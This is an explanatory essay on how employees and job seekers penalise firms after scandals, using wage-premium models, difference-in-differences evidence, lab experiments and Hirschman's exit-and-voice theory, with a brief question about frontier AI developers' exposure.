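# How employees and job seekers punish employers for scandals, and whether AI developers are unusually exposed

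## How a scandal reaches a firm through its workers

When a company's wrongdoing becomes public, regulators may fine it, customers may go elsewhere and investors may sell its shares. Job seekers can also stop applying, employees can resign or protest, and those who stay can ask for more money. Economists and management researchers study these reactions by workers as a possible check on corporate behaviour that needs no new law or court. They study many kinds of scandal. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* (2019) lists examples from the business press, including Volkswagen's emissions fraud, account fraud at Wells Fargo, sexual harassment at Uber and the misuse of data at Facebook.

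A *misconduct revelation* occurs when people outside a firm learn of its wrongdoing or a serious lapse. A *talent sanction* is the harm the firm suffers from how workers and applicants respond. The *talent cost* is the money value of that harm, which includes higher pay, the replacement of workers who leave, and delayed or lost work. The usual argument is that a scandal should hurt frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, more than most firms because their leading researchers are scarce and can change employers easily.

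### Five links

A scandal can improve a firm's conduct through its workers only if five things happen. The misconduct must come out, workers or applicants must learn of it and understand it, some of them must act on what they know, their actions must hurt the firm, and its managers must respond by changing the conduct.

In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) described a similar sequence for laws that make companies publish information, such as calorie counts on menus. In their "action cycle", people must see and understand the information and let it affect their choices, and companies must then notice the changed choices and respond as the law intended. They found that many such policies fail, and that the failures occur all along the cycle. They wrote mostly about consumers, but it is easy to imagine the same failures among workers. An employee may never hear of a regulator's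 notice about a distant division, or may hear of it and not care. One who does care may stay because she has a mortgage and no other offer. If she leaves anyway, the firm may fill her post within a week at the same salary. If the post stays empty for months, her managers may conclude that the firm pays too little and raise the salary without changing the conduct that made her leave.

If each of the five links holds four times out of five, given that the earlier ones have held, the whole chain holds about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The figures are invented, but they illustrate why evidence for one link is of little use in judging the next. A wave of resignations establishes that workers acted, but not that the firm lost anything by it or that the managers then behaved differently.

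Managers who expect a backlash may act early to prevent it. Weil and his co-authors cite research on chemical companies that had to disclose their toxic pollution, some of which cut it before the public or the press had reacted. Similarly, a firm where nobody has resigned in protest might have already changed its behavior because its managers feared resignations, which makes pressure from workers hard to measure by resignations alone.

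### Three reasons for the same resignation

Ines, a hypothetical actuary, works at an insurance company. A newspaper reports that the company has for years rejected claims it knew were valid, and three weeks later she resigns.

An actuary who leaves an insurer during a scandal over refused claims may think the practice is wrong and want no part in it, which is moral objection. Or she may have no strong feelings about the claims but fear career stigma, the penalty a worker suffers with later employers for having been at a disgraced firm. Or she may expect a large fine and the job cuts that tend to follow one. Her employer's records would be the same in each case, showing only that an actuary left in March. But the company would have had to do different things to keep her. If she objected morally, it would have had to start paying the claims or pay her a good deal more. If she feared for her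 reputation, a public finding that cleared her department might have been enough. If she feared for her job, a two-year employment guarantee would have kept her, even if the company went on refusing claims.

There is some experimental evidence for moral objection. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, ran a laboratory labour market in which the job meant making a dishonest statement and reducing a donation to a good cause. In their second experiment the number of jobs was fixed, so declining one prevented no harm because somebody else took it. A person who accepted could even reduce the damage, at some cost to themselves. Someone who cared only about consequences would have had good reason to take the job, but the more morally motivated participants still held back. They seem to have minded being involved, regardless of the difference it made. However,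 the experimenters disclosed who had taken the work, so the result may partly reflect a wish to look decent, which is hard to separate from fear of stigma. The job itself was also objectionable, whereas Ines's own calculations may be perfectly honest.

Workers have reason to fear stigma. Groysberg, Lin and Serafeim (2017), in *Does Financial Misconduct Affect the Future Compensation of Alumni Managers?*, studied 2,034 executives from the records of a large search firm. Some had left a company before it committed financial misconduct and were never implicated. When they changed jobs, they still received less than comparable executives, by nearly 4% according to Ethical Systems' *The Scandal Effect*, a summary by the same researchers. The penalty was larger for people who had worked in finance or held senior posts, and for more recent scandals.

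Groysberg and his co-authors suggest that a new employer can pay a candidate less even when it believes the candidate did nothing wrong. The employer pays for a background check and learns privately that the candidate is clean. Rival employers haven't seen the check and remain wary, so the candidate has fewer competing offers and the employer can offer less. The finding gives applicants a reason to avoid a firm tarnished by scandal. It is less clear what current employees would gain by leaving, since these executives had left long before the scandal and were still paid less.

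Fear of losing a job is a separate reason to avoid a firm, and it doesn't require misconduct. In *Boarding a Sinking Ship?*, Brown and Matsa (2012) studied applications to large financial firms during the recession that began in 2007. As a firm's financial distress grew, it attracted fewer and weaker applicants, especially where unemployment support was thin. Job seekers also judged firms' financial health fairly accurately. They had reason to be cautious. According to NBER's *Job Applications to Distressed Firms*, people who lose a job may wait a long time for another and earn less when they find it, and those whose skills fit only one firm probably lose most.

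Fear for the job is a response to the firm's prospects, while moral objection and fear of stigma are responses to the misconduct itself. If the insurer had instead lost the same amount of money in a flood, fear for her job would still lead Ines to leave, but objections to the refused claims or worries about how they would look on her CV would not. Fear of stigma is a less direct response to the misconduct than moral objection, because it depends on what other employers think, or on what they think their rivals think. Fear for the job can add to the damage from fines and lost customers, but it puts no extra pressure on a firm rich enough to absorb them.

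*Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* tries to exclude this motive by leaving accounting fraud and product recalls off its list of scandals, because those carry news about the business itself. But the list still includes Volkswagen's emissions fraud and the data breach at the credit bureau Equifax, and an employee could reasonably have worried about the company's future after either.

### What a bad name adds to the wage

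A worker's *outside option* is the best alternative job she could take. For Ines, it might be a standing offer from a rival insurer. A *compensating wage premium* is the extra pay a worker requires to accept a job with an unattractive feature, such as night shifts. Here the unattractive feature is the employer's reputation. Schneider and his co-authors quote Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed the high pay of opera singers and dancers partly to public disapproval of their work. He predicted that their pay would fall if this disapproval softened, because more people would then apply.

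Their own model is short enough to use directly. A worker accepts a job if

wage − effort − (aversion × perceived immorality) ≥ outside option

where effort stands for everything tiresome about the job apart from its morals, and aversion measures how much this particular worker minds. Moving the terms around gives the lowest wage she will take. Suppose that Ines's outside option is worth 80,000 a year to her, after allowing for the effort it would involve, that the effort of her present job costs her 20,000, and that the insurer pays her 104,000. The scandal moves the company from 0 to 4 on a scale of perceived immorality. Ines would give up 2,000 a year to avoid each point on that scale. Her colleague Tomas would give up 500.

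| | Ines, before | Ines, after | Tomas, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option | 80,000 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Effort | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Aversion × perceived immorality | 0 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Lowest acceptable wage | 100,000 | 108,000 | 102,000 |
| Choice at a wage of 104,000 | stays | leaves | stays |

Observed pay rises can understate how much workers mind a scandal. Ines's required wage rises by 8,000, but the insurer can keep her with a raise of 4,000 because it was already paying her more than she needed. If a milder scandal had raised her required wage by only 3,000, she would have stayed without a raise, and a researcher would have recorded no reaction. Outside options also affect the response. If the rival's offer had been worth 84,000, Ines would have been close to leaving before the newspaper appeared, and almost any scandal would have made her leave.

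If the insurer must pay its actuaries equally, keeping Ines costs 8,000 a year, half of which goes to Tomas, who would have stayed anyway. If it lets her go, it has to replace her. The Tuck School of Business' *Corporate Scandals Increase Employee Turnover, Study Finds* repeats a common estimate that replacing a worker costs a full year's salary, though this is a rule of thumb and the cost surely varies a great deal from job to job. The people willing to take her place may also resemble Tomas. This is *sorting*, in which people who mind a firm's conduct go elsewhere and are replaced by people who mind it less.

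The model covers only aversion to the misconduct, but fear of stigma or redundancy would also raise the wage a worker requires. An employer that suddenly has to pay recruits 8,000 more cannot tell from the increase alone which of these motives is behind it.

Resigning is only one of Ines's options. In *Exit and voice*, the economist Albert O. Hirschman (2008) distinguishes two responses to an unsatisfactory relationship. *Exit* is withdrawing from it, and *voice* is trying to improve it through communication. Ines exits if she resigns, and a job seeker exits, in effect, by never applying. Ines uses voice if she objects to her manager, signs a petition, refuses to process the disputed claims or takes the files to a regulator. A person can also do both, for example by publishing a resignation letter.

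Researchers mostly observe exit, using the *separation rate*, the share of a firm's workers who leave in a given period. If 300 of a firm's 2,000 employees leave within a year, the rate is 15%. The rate includes both people who quit and people the firm dismissed, which makes it hard to tell how many workers chose to leave after a scandal.

### Telling the scandal apart from everything else

Suppose the separation rate at a group of scandal-hit firms rises from 12% to 18%. Some of the rise may have other causes, such as a strong job market that led people everywhere to change jobs. Researchers usually correct for this with *difference-in-differences*, which means measuring the change at similar firms without a scandal over the same period and subtracting it. If the rate at those firms rose from 11% to 13%, the estimated effect of the scandals is 6 percentage points minus 2, or 4 points. The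 two groups can start at different rates because the method compares only the changes.

In the best-known example, which *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) describes, David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in April 1992, with fast-food employment in neighbouring Pennsylvania. The subtraction depends on an assumption economists call parallel trends, which is that without the event, the average outcome would have changed by the same amount in both groups (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, 2025).

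Nobody can check this assumption directly, because nobody can observe how the scandal-hit firms would have fared without the scandal. Researchers usually check instead whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, point out that this gives only partial reassurance, since trends can match before an event and diverge after it for an unrelated reason. Sometimes the trends differ even before the event. When Wang and colleagues re-examined the minimum-wage rises that several American states made in 2007, the simple comparison gave a fall of 2.77% in teenage employment. The same comparison gave a fall of 3.9% for 2006, before the rises had happened.

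The method is hard to apply to scandals because they often coincide with other events. Layoffs, a falling share price and new management may all come within the same few months, and each can raise the separation rate even if no worker objects to the misconduct. Layoffs raise it by definition. A fall in the share price is a pay cut for anyone who receives part of their salary in shares, and new executives reorganise departments and bring in their own people.

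If the firm was already in decline and would have cut jobs that year anyway, the parallel trends assumption fails and the estimate of the scandal's effect is wrong. If the scandal itself caused the layoffs, the estimate may correctly measure its total effect on the workforce, but not how workers chose to respond to the misconduct. Better comparison firms help with the first problem, but the second requires different data, such as records that separate resignations from dismissals, or measures of job seekers' interest, which layoffs don't automatically change.

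The estimate can also be too low if some insiders learn of the wrongdoing and leave before the press reports it, because their departures raise the "before" figure. The scandal may also affect the comparison firms, since they may be rivals that hire the people who leave.

### Discipline or absorption

Few people would dispute that some workers react to some scandals. They disagree about the last two links, the cost to the firm and the change in its conduct. On one view, managers know that a scandal will make good people harder to find and keep, so they behave better when they expect this to cost more than the misconduct would bring in. On the other, firms absorb the pressure by paying a premium where they must and hiring people like Tomas where they can. They may even end up with fewer internal critics than before because, as Hirschman (1994) argued, voice weakens when the people who care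 most about quality leave first.

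## The case that talent markets discipline misconduct

Anyone who holds that workers keep firms honest is committed to five premises:

1. Enough workers care about how their employer behaves.
2. They find out when it behaves badly.
3. They have somewhere better to go.
4. The firm finds it expensive to replace them, or to persuade them to stay.
5. Managers foresee all this when they decide what to do.

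Talent markets can discipline misconduct even if few workers care about it, as long as those who do are hard to replace. Their departure costs the employer about as much whatever their reasons for leaving.

Workers are more likely to find out about misconduct if somebody collects what each of them knows. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2018), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay and an employer could keep the work but refuse to pay for it. They set up 36 employers and gave some good ratings, some bad ratings and some none on Turkopticon, a separate site where workers rate employers. The well-rated employers recruited about twice as fast as the badly rated ones. The researchers estimated that a badly rated employer would have had to offer almost three times the pay to recruit as fast as a well-rated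 one. When Turkopticon crashed, badly rated employers hardly suffered, presumably because they had been relying on workers who never looked at it. In the researchers' model, employers keep paying only while enough workers are informed. However, these ratings were about whether workers got paid, which matters to them more directly than, say, pollution in a distant river.

To punish an employer by leaving, workers need an offer from a cleaner one. The scandal at Ines's insurer raised the lowest wage she would accept from it by 8,000, assuming the rival insurer was clean. If the rival refuses valid claims just as often, its offer is also worth 8,000 less to her, and her lowest acceptable wage returns to its earlier level. When every firm in an industry engages in the same misconduct, workers can't punish one by moving to another.

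Departures must also harm the employer if they are to discipline it. The economists MacLeod and Malcomson (1989) found that an informal employment agreement can hold without a court to enforce it only if the job produces a surplus, meaning that the worker and the firm together do better than they would apart. If the insurer could replace Ines tomorrow with somebody equally good at the same wage, it would lose nothing when she left, however angry she was.

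Punishment deters managers only if they foresee it. Those who don't consider resignations until employees quit will still be punished, but too late to prevent the misconduct.

### Reputation as security for unwritten promises

Much of what an employer promises is not in the contract. A firm may let its staff believe that it will promote people fairly, or that it won't dismiss them after one bad quarter, but employees can rarely sue if it does otherwise. Economists in the 1980s asked why firms would keep such promises, and one answer was that they need a good reputation to hire. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* traces the theory to Holmstrom's *Contractual Models of the Labor Market* (1981), Carmichael's *Reputations in the labor market* (1984) and Bull's *The Existence of Self-Enforcing Implicit Contracts* (1987).

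Holmstrom used layoffs as his example. Workers cannot see how badly a recession hurts a particular firm, so they cannot tell whether it really had to lay people off. They go by what it did last time. If it kept 90% of its workers through the last recession, they expect it to keep 90% through the next, and they ask for a wage that makes the job as good as any other:

(chance of keeping the job × value of the wage) + (chance of losing it × value of income without work) = value of the best offer elsewhere

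Suppose recessions come one year in five, other jobs are worth 50,000 a year, and a laid-off worker gets 20,000. A firm that kept 90% of its workers in the last recession offers a 98% chance of keeping the job (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) and has to pay about 50,600 to match other jobs. A firm that kept only half offers a 90% chance and has to pay about 53,300. A firm that lays people off too freely therefore stands to pay about 2,700 more per worker each year until the next recession, when it has a chance to repair its reputation. The difference would be larger if workers were cautious.

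The deposit restrains the firm more when the firm places more value on later years. Holmstrom expressed this with a discount factor between 0 and 1. At 0, the firm considers only the present, and in a recession it lays off everyone who brings in less than their wage. As the factor approaches 1, the firm behaves almost as if it had signed a contract promising job security.

He guessed that reputation would work only for fairly simple events that recur regularly. That is a problem for applying the theory to scandals. Recessions happen often enough for workers to compare one with the next, but a firm might have one bribery scandal in thirty years, and its next scandal might be about something else.

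In Bull's model, a firm keeps its unwritten promises to protect its reputation among its current employees rather than in the wider labour market. If that is right, some of the damage from a broken promise may never appear in resignations or job applications, because staff can stay and do only what they have to.

### From colleagues to outsiders

Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, compared workforces in which only the wronged employee withdraws goodwill after a broken promise with workforces in which everyone does, even those who lost nothing. A firm whose workers react together has far more to lose from a single breach, so its promises are easier to believe. Managers seem to fear this general reaction. Levin cites research by Truman Bewley, who argued that managers hesitate to cut pay or lay people off because they expect morale to collapse among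 those who remain. IBM and Hewlett-Packard, both long known for job security, met widespread discontent when they laid off workers in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The discipline view extends this reasoning to people outside the firm. The insurer's policyholders trusted it to pay valid claims, and it refused when refusing was profitable. Ines trusts the same managers to pay a bonus in March that no contract guarantees. The refused claims give her some evidence of how they act when honoring someone's trust costs the firm money.

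This is plausible, but it works only if she learns something new about the people in charge from the misconduct. If she thinks any insurer would have done the same under the same pressure, or that her managers cheat strangers but treat their own staff fairly, she has no new reason to worry about her bonus. Firms can also encourage groups of workers to see their fortunes as separate. Levin describes how Microsoft gave thousands of temporary workers badges of a different colour in the 1980s and 1990s and left them out of the company picnic, though many had worked there for years. The president of a firm that supplied some of them said that people who know a job is temporary don't feel betrayed when it ends.

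### Penalties that no court imposes

Research on share prices gives this view some support, because it suggests that a damaged reputation can cost a firm much more than legal penalties do. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined the 585 firms that American federal authorities pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their accounts. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per firm, but the firms lost on average 38% of their market value as the news came out. Part of that loss was a correction to a share price based on false accounts, and part reflected expected legal costs. After subtracting both, the paper attributes the rest, about two-thirds of the total loss and more than 7.5 times the legal penalties, to lost reputation.

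The loss was larger at firms that relied more on unwritten understandings, as the theory predicts. However, the researchers attribute it to investors, customers and suppliers changing the terms on which they deal with the firm. Their explanation does not mention employees, and a share price cannot show how much of the fall, if any, came from trouble with staff.

Some British evidence points the other way. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo found reputational losses where a firm had wronged its own customers or investors, but not where it had wronged third parties. In a column for the economics site VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs to third parties. Their finding is a problem for the argument about Ines's bonus, because employees of a firm that cheats outsiders are in much the same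 position as customers who read that it has cheated somebody else. If those customers don't conclude that they will be next, employees may not either. A talent sanction would then have to come mainly from moral objection and fear of stigma.

### When misconduct stops paying

For a firm that weighs only money, misconduct is unprofitable when

gain < chance of exposure × (fine + lost business + talent cost)

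This assumes that the firm keeps the gain even if the misconduct comes out. The talent cost has three parts:

talent cost = (wage premium × payroll × duration) + (extra leavers × replacement cost) + value of work lost

The premium is a percentage, and the payroll should include only the people who receive it. Extra leavers are those who would have stayed without the scandal. Work lost includes the reduced effort of people who stay. The parts are connected, since a firm that pays a higher premium will usually lose fewer people.

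The chance of getting caught is the hardest figure to estimate. Karpoff and colleagues note that the number of federal enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of firms that restated their accounts over the same years. If half of the restatements were innocent corrections, the implied chance of getting caught is about 80%. They call these estimates very rough. The comparison also leaves out firms that falsified their accounts, never corrected them and escaped notice, so the true chance could be much lower.

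Now consider an example with invented figures. Two companies can each make 30 million by hiding a defect in a product. Each has a 40% chance of being exposed, which would bring a fine of 20 million and 30 million in lost business. Without a talent cost, the expected penalty is 20 million (0.4 × 50 million), so hiding the defect is profitable. It becomes unprofitable only if exposure also brings a talent cost of more than 25 million (30 ÷ 0.4 − 50). Both companies have a payroll of 150 million, but one employs 1,000 specialist engineers and the other 5,000 warehouse packers.

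| | Engineers | Packers |
|---|---|---|
| Premium × payroll × duration | 5% × 150m × 2 years = 15m | 1% × 150m × 1 year = 1.5m |
| Extra leavers × replacement cost | 60 × 150,000 = 9m | 150 × 10,000 = 1.5m |
| Work lost | 8m | 1m |
| Talent cost | 32m | 4m |
| Expected penalty | 0.4 × 82m = 32.8m | 0.4 × 54m = 21.6m |
| Gain from hiding the defect | 30m | 30m |
| Net result of hiding it | loss of 2.8m | profit of 8.4m |

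The engineers' response makes hiding the defect unprofitable, but only by a small margin. If the chance of exposure were 35%, the expected penalty would be 28.7 million and hiding the defect would be profitable again. It would also be profitable if the company could limit the raise to new recruits who earn a tenth of the payroll, because the premium would then cost 1.5 million instead of 15 million. If the secret were worth 60 million, the talent cost would have to exceed 100 million, or two-thirds of a year's payroll, to make hiding the defect unprofitable.

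One real estimate suggests that replacing employees who leave costs a firm little compared with the fine. In a study of turnover described by the Tuck School of Business, Mark DesJardine and Forrest Briscoe estimated this cost at up to $10 million for a representative firm in their sample of large American companies, when penalties for its violations came to 5% of annual revenue. For a firm with $2 billion in revenue, those penalties would be $100 million. But the estimate leaves out any pay premium and any lost work, which together made up most of the engineers' talent cost.

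### Where the effect should be strongest

If talent markets discipline misconduct, firms should suffer most from scandals where skills are scarce, because scarcity tends to raise all three parts of the talent cost. They should also suffer more when rivals have cleaner records and when workers can easily learn what their employer has done. Better information may also raise the chance of exposure, which increases the expected fine and lost business as well as the expected talent cost. Frontier AI developers seem to rely on scarce skills, but their rivals may not have cleaner records.

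The early evidence is mixed. *Firm Reputation and the Labor Market* found that highly educated job seekers, who tend to have better outside options, lost the most interest in scandal-hit firms. DesJardine told Tuck School of Business that the leavers in his study tended to join firms in the same industry without recent violations, which is consistent with the premise that they have somewhere better to go. But *Talent loss adds hidden cost to corporate misconduct* (2026), a news report on the same study, says employees left across levels of seniority, education and income. That fits less well with the prediction about scarce skills, although equal departure rates would still cost firms more when leavers are harder to replace.

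### Managers who leave before the bill arrives

The deterrence condition treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but in practice a few executives decide whether to hide a defect, and they may leave before anyone finds out. Suppose the head of the engineering company plans to retire in three years and sees only a 20% chance of exposure before then. If she counts only what would happen before she retires, she compares an expected loss of 16.4 million (0.2 × 82 million) with a gain of 30 million and hides the defect, even though the company's expected loss exceeds its gain. In Holmstrom's terms, her short horizon brings the firm's discount factor close to 0.

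Defenders of the view can reply that executives usually own shares. Investors mark the shares down as soon as they expect resignations, so an executive who still holds hers bears her part of several years of talent costs at once. This deters her only if the news breaks before she sells. *Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (1992) argues that people near retirement have less reason to care about their reputation in the job market, so their pay should depend most on results in those last years, and its evidence on chief executives' pay supports this. But such pay could make concealment more tempting, because hiding a defect keeps the share price up and an executive who can sell on the day she retires gains if it stays hidden until then.

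Concern for her later career may also restrain a manager. Groysberg and his co-authors found that leaving early doesn't completely protect her from career stigma, but the pay penalty they measured is small compared with a large bonus, and it doesn't affect someone who never takes another job. Worry about her career can also distort a manager's judgement while she is still in the job, because it can give her a different attitude to risk from the firm's (Holmstrom 1999).

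When executives can sell their shares as soon as they leave, the threat of losing staff will deter one close to retirement only if she expects the misconduct to come out soon. A board could solve much of this problem by making executives keep their shares for some years after they leave.

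## The case that firms absorb the cost and lose their critics

Sceptics make two arguments against the idea that talent markets discipline firms. The first is that a firm can use money to settle trouble with its staff without changing its conduct. The second is that its conduct gets worse, because resignations remove the people who would have objected next time.

The two arguments partly conflict, because a firm can either pay its critics enough to stay or save the money and lose them. Evidence that firms pay more after a scandal therefore does little to show that they lose their critics, and may be evidence against that.

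### Misconduct at a price

Suppose Ines's insurer employs 200 actuaries at 104,000 each and makes 5 million a year by refusing valid claims. After the scandal, actuaries like Ines want 108,000. Raising all 200 salaries to that level adds 800,000 a year to the running cost of refusing claims, which still leaves the insurer 4.2 million a year better off than if it had paid them.

This extra pay has no particular connection to the harm. A court can base a fine on what policyholders lost, but the extra pay depends on how much actuaries dislike the work and what other jobs they can get. It also goes to the actuaries rather than the policyholders.

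The cost to the insurer falls if it lets its objectors leave. If all 200 actuaries were like Tomas, who will stay for 102,000, it would not have to raise pay at all. An employer only has to pay enough to satisfy the most reluctant person it needs, so its wages may hardly change even if most people in the profession despise it.

In a small survey described in his 2016 newspaper column *The Incalculable Value of Finding a Job You Love*, the economist Robert Frank asked final-year students at Cornell University to choose between two jobs writing advertising copy. One was for an American Cancer Society campaign against teenage smoking, the other for a tobacco industry campaign to encourage it. With equal pay and conditions, almost 90% chose the Cancer Society. When Frank asked how much more the tobacco job would have to pay for them to switch, the average answer was over 80%.

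The tobacco campaign could still hire without paying a premium if it needed only one copywriter in ten, because slightly more than one student in ten did not choose the Cancer Society even at equal pay. The students were also choosing between hypothetical jobs, so they gave up no real money.

The insurer has options besides pay. It could send disputed claims to a contractor in another city whose staff have never heard of the scandal, or leave some posts empty until press coverage fades. It could also advertise. In the model of Schneider and colleagues, workers respond to how immoral a job seems, and an advertising campaign may change that more cheaply than paying claims would. They note that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International thought their recruitment difficulties serious enough to disclose to shareholders, and that tobacco companies have run image campaigns aimed at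 recruits while continuing to sell cigarettes.

### When higher pay prevents harm

Schneider and colleagues found signs of a premium in actual wages for working in industries seen as immoral. They asked people in Switzerland to rate the morality of various industries and compared the ratings with pay between 2010 and 2016, adjusting for differences such as workers' age, experience and duties. An industry that scored one standard deviation worse (roughly the typical distance from the average) paid between 7.4% and 14.8% more per hour, depending on which industries they included and who rated them. However, weapons makers and tobacco wholesalers may pay well for reasons unrelated to morals. They have also had bad reputations for a long time, so the figures may not apply to a firm that has only just lost its good reputation.

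The same researchers' laboratory markets deal with the first problem, because only the morality of the work varied. In their first experiment, 240 participants in groups of six bid over 15 rounds for jobs advising a client which of ten options to choose. In the neutral version, the worker recommended an option that earned the client money and paid for a child's malaria treatment. In the immoral version, the worker had to recommend the one option that earned the client nothing and took a treatment away, while stating in writing that it would save the most children. Neutral jobs eventually paid about 2.90 francs. Immoral jobs paid about 2.60 francs more on average, and the gap grew over the rounds.

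Some of the immoral jobs stayed empty even at the higher wage, because each simulated employer had a limit on what it would pay. The immoral markets filled fewer than four jobs a round on average, while the neutral markets settled at six. The workers' reluctance therefore prevented some of the harmful advice.

In the second experiment, refusing a job prevented nothing, because computer players took any job that people refused. The immoral job involved passing on a false statement about gun deaths and moving donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association (NRA). It paid 0.95 francs in the last five rounds, compared with about 0.60 for a similar job that helped the gun-safety group.

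Whether a wage premium deters misconduct or only makes it more expensive seems to depend on how profitable the misconduct is. A firm that makes a little from each act will give some of it up as wages rise, but one that makes a great deal will pay the higher wages. If so, the sceptics' first argument is most persuasive where misconduct is most profitable.

### Who takes the job

Before the bidding, Schneider and colleagues measured how much each participant cared about acting morally. Participants reported the result of a die roll, knowing that a higher number would earn them more and that a lie could cost a stranger and a charity money. In the first experiment, 66 of the 240 participants lied for gain. They later worked in about 76% of the rounds when the job was immoral, compared with about 50% for everyone else. In the second experiment, the figures were about 65% and 44%. When the job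 was neutral, the two groups worked about equally often.

The people who minded immoral work least ended up doing more of it, as the sceptics would expect. Those who would have given dishonest advice for ordinary pay also collected a premium, which existed only because other people had refused.

It is less clear that they then behaved worse than others would have, and some gave up money to limit the harm they did. In the second experiment, workers could give up 0.20 francs to move less money to the NRA or, in the helpful version of the job, to move more money away from it. Those who had lied about the die did so in 16% of cases, compared with 40% for the rest. But workers in the harmful job gave up the money 17 percentage points more often than workers in the helpful one, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that these workers may have been easing their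 consciences, or could better afford to be generous because they were paid more. When the researchers allowed for the difference in pay, the gap shrank to about 10 points, which could be due to chance.

### How large is the indifferent pool?

A firm can replace people who object to its conduct only if enough indifferent people can do the job. In *Polarizing Corporations*, Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues (2024) asked 1,206 users of a large Brazilian job site to rate 20 invented job advertisements each. The researchers randomly varied the pay, the benefits and the employer's environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. Participants knew the jobs were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because they also knew the site would use their ratings to suggest real vacancies.

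On average, a sign of good ESG practices raised interest in a job as much as an extra 426 reais a month would, which is about 10% of the participants' average wage. The researchers note that *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2020) found pay differences of similar size between responsible and other firms in Swedish records. But the preference was close to zero among people without a degree. In a model of the labour market that the researchers fitted to the ratings, skilled workers valued good ESG practices as much as a pay rise of about 16%, and unskilled workers as much as one of about 1.4%.

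The governance statements, which covered bribery, corruption and whistleblowing, were the closest to misconduct. They had no statistically significant effect on average, although Rauter (2025), in *Is ESG Making the Job Market More Polarized?*, a summary by one of the researchers, says that highly educated people valued them most. An insurer could therefore probably replace its call-centre staff quite easily but might struggle to replace its actuaries. But the advertisements contained only good news, and someone unmoved by a promise not to pay bribes might still avoid a company that has just admitted paying them.

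### From an afternoon's work to a career

Laboratory markets can show that, all else equal, immoral work pays more and attracts people who mind it less, but they are a poor guide to how large these effects would be in a career. They may exaggerate how readily people refuse such work, because a participant in Zurich who refused the dishonest job gave up a few francs a round, while an actuary who resigns may give up a salary she needs for her mortgage.

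The study could also understate the effect, because the researchers disclosed who had taken the work only to people who were very unlikely to know those workers. An actuary's friends, relatives and later employers can see, for years, where the actuary has worked.

The participants also knew the work was harmful before they decided whether to take it, whereas employees learn of a scandal when they already have colleagues they like and a pension building up. They may also find it easy to believe that the wrongdoing happened in another part of the firm. The premium lasted for 15 rounds, but that is little evidence of whether anger lasts for more than a year.

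Several days before the first experiment, participants rated how willing they would be to work in various real industries. Those who later did more of the immoral work had said they were more willing to join industries that other people considered immoral. These ratings are only stated preferences, but they suggest that participants' choices in the experiment weren't just a reaction to an odd game.

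### Losing the people who complain

Hirschman's argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which doesn't depend on pay, began with the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though lorries had taken much of their business. Hirschman thought this competition had made the railways less likely to improve. They could rely on public money, so losing customers did them little harm. And the customers who switched to lorries were the ones who would have complained most if they had been unable to leave.

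To explain why these people leave first, he compared a price rise with a fall in quality. A price rise drives away customers who were barely willing to buy, but a fall in quality can drive away those who valued the product most, because they notice the decline and will pay for something better. Similarly, a pay cut drives out employees who care most about pay, while a scandal drives out those who care most about conduct, who are also the ones likely to question a doubtful refusal.

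Resignations make a firm's conduct worse only if managers were open to persuasion by the people who left and feel the departures too little to change course. If the resignations hurt enough, they may be what corrects the firm, and if managers were already ignoring the objectors, little influence is lost when they leave.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, 20 of whom are objectors, meaning they would speak up about misconduct. After a scandal, ten of the objectors leave. People like them have stopped applying, so the firm replaces all ten with people who are indifferent. It assigns its staff at random to 20 teams of five.

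| | Before the scandal | After |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors among 100 employees | 20 | 10 |
| Teams with at least one objector | about 14 | about 8 |
| Teams with at least two objectors | about 5 | 1 or 2 |

The number of objectors has halved, but the number of teams in which two of them could support each other has fallen by about 70%, which matters if people are reluctant to object alone. The loss could be greater still, because the ten who left probably included those who minded most and those with the best job offers, who risked least by annoying a manager.

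Fewer employees would also resign over the next scandal, even if it were just as serious. If half of the remaining objectors left each time, five would resign after a second scandal and two or three after a third.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that recruits come from an indifferent pool. If one recruit in five were an objector, as before the scandal, the firm would hire two objectors and end up with 12. Objectors may also start applying again once the scandal fades. If 15% of staff then left each year for unrelated reasons and the normal mix of recruits replaced them, the firm would be back to about 15 objectors within four years.

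Losing objectors might have little effect on everyday conduct. Suppose objectors make a costly but less harmful choice 40% of the time and everyone else 16% of the time, as the more and less morally concerned participants did in the second experiment. Replacing ten objectors would then lower the firm's overall rate only from about 21% to 18%. If Hirschman is right, most of the damage would come from losing the objections they would have raised.

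### When objectors have leverage

The sceptics' case is weaker if the firm can't do without particular people. If two of the ten who left were the only employees who understood how the firm priced its products, a higher salary would have helped only if it had kept those two, and some people may refuse whatever the pay. In the first laboratory experiment, 21.5% of the more morally concerned participants never offered to do the immoral job, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs, about 17 times the neutral wage.

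The workers who object to a firm's conduct may also be the ones it most wants. *Social responsibility messages and worker wage requirements* (Burbano, 2016) reports an experiment in which some prospective workers for short-term online jobs were told about the employer's social responsibility. This lowered average wage demands only slightly, but the highest performers gave up the extra pay they would otherwise have asked for. In a second experiment, similar information reduced wage bids by 44%. Both experiments tested good news about an employer, and workers may not react as strongly, or may react more strongly, to bad news.

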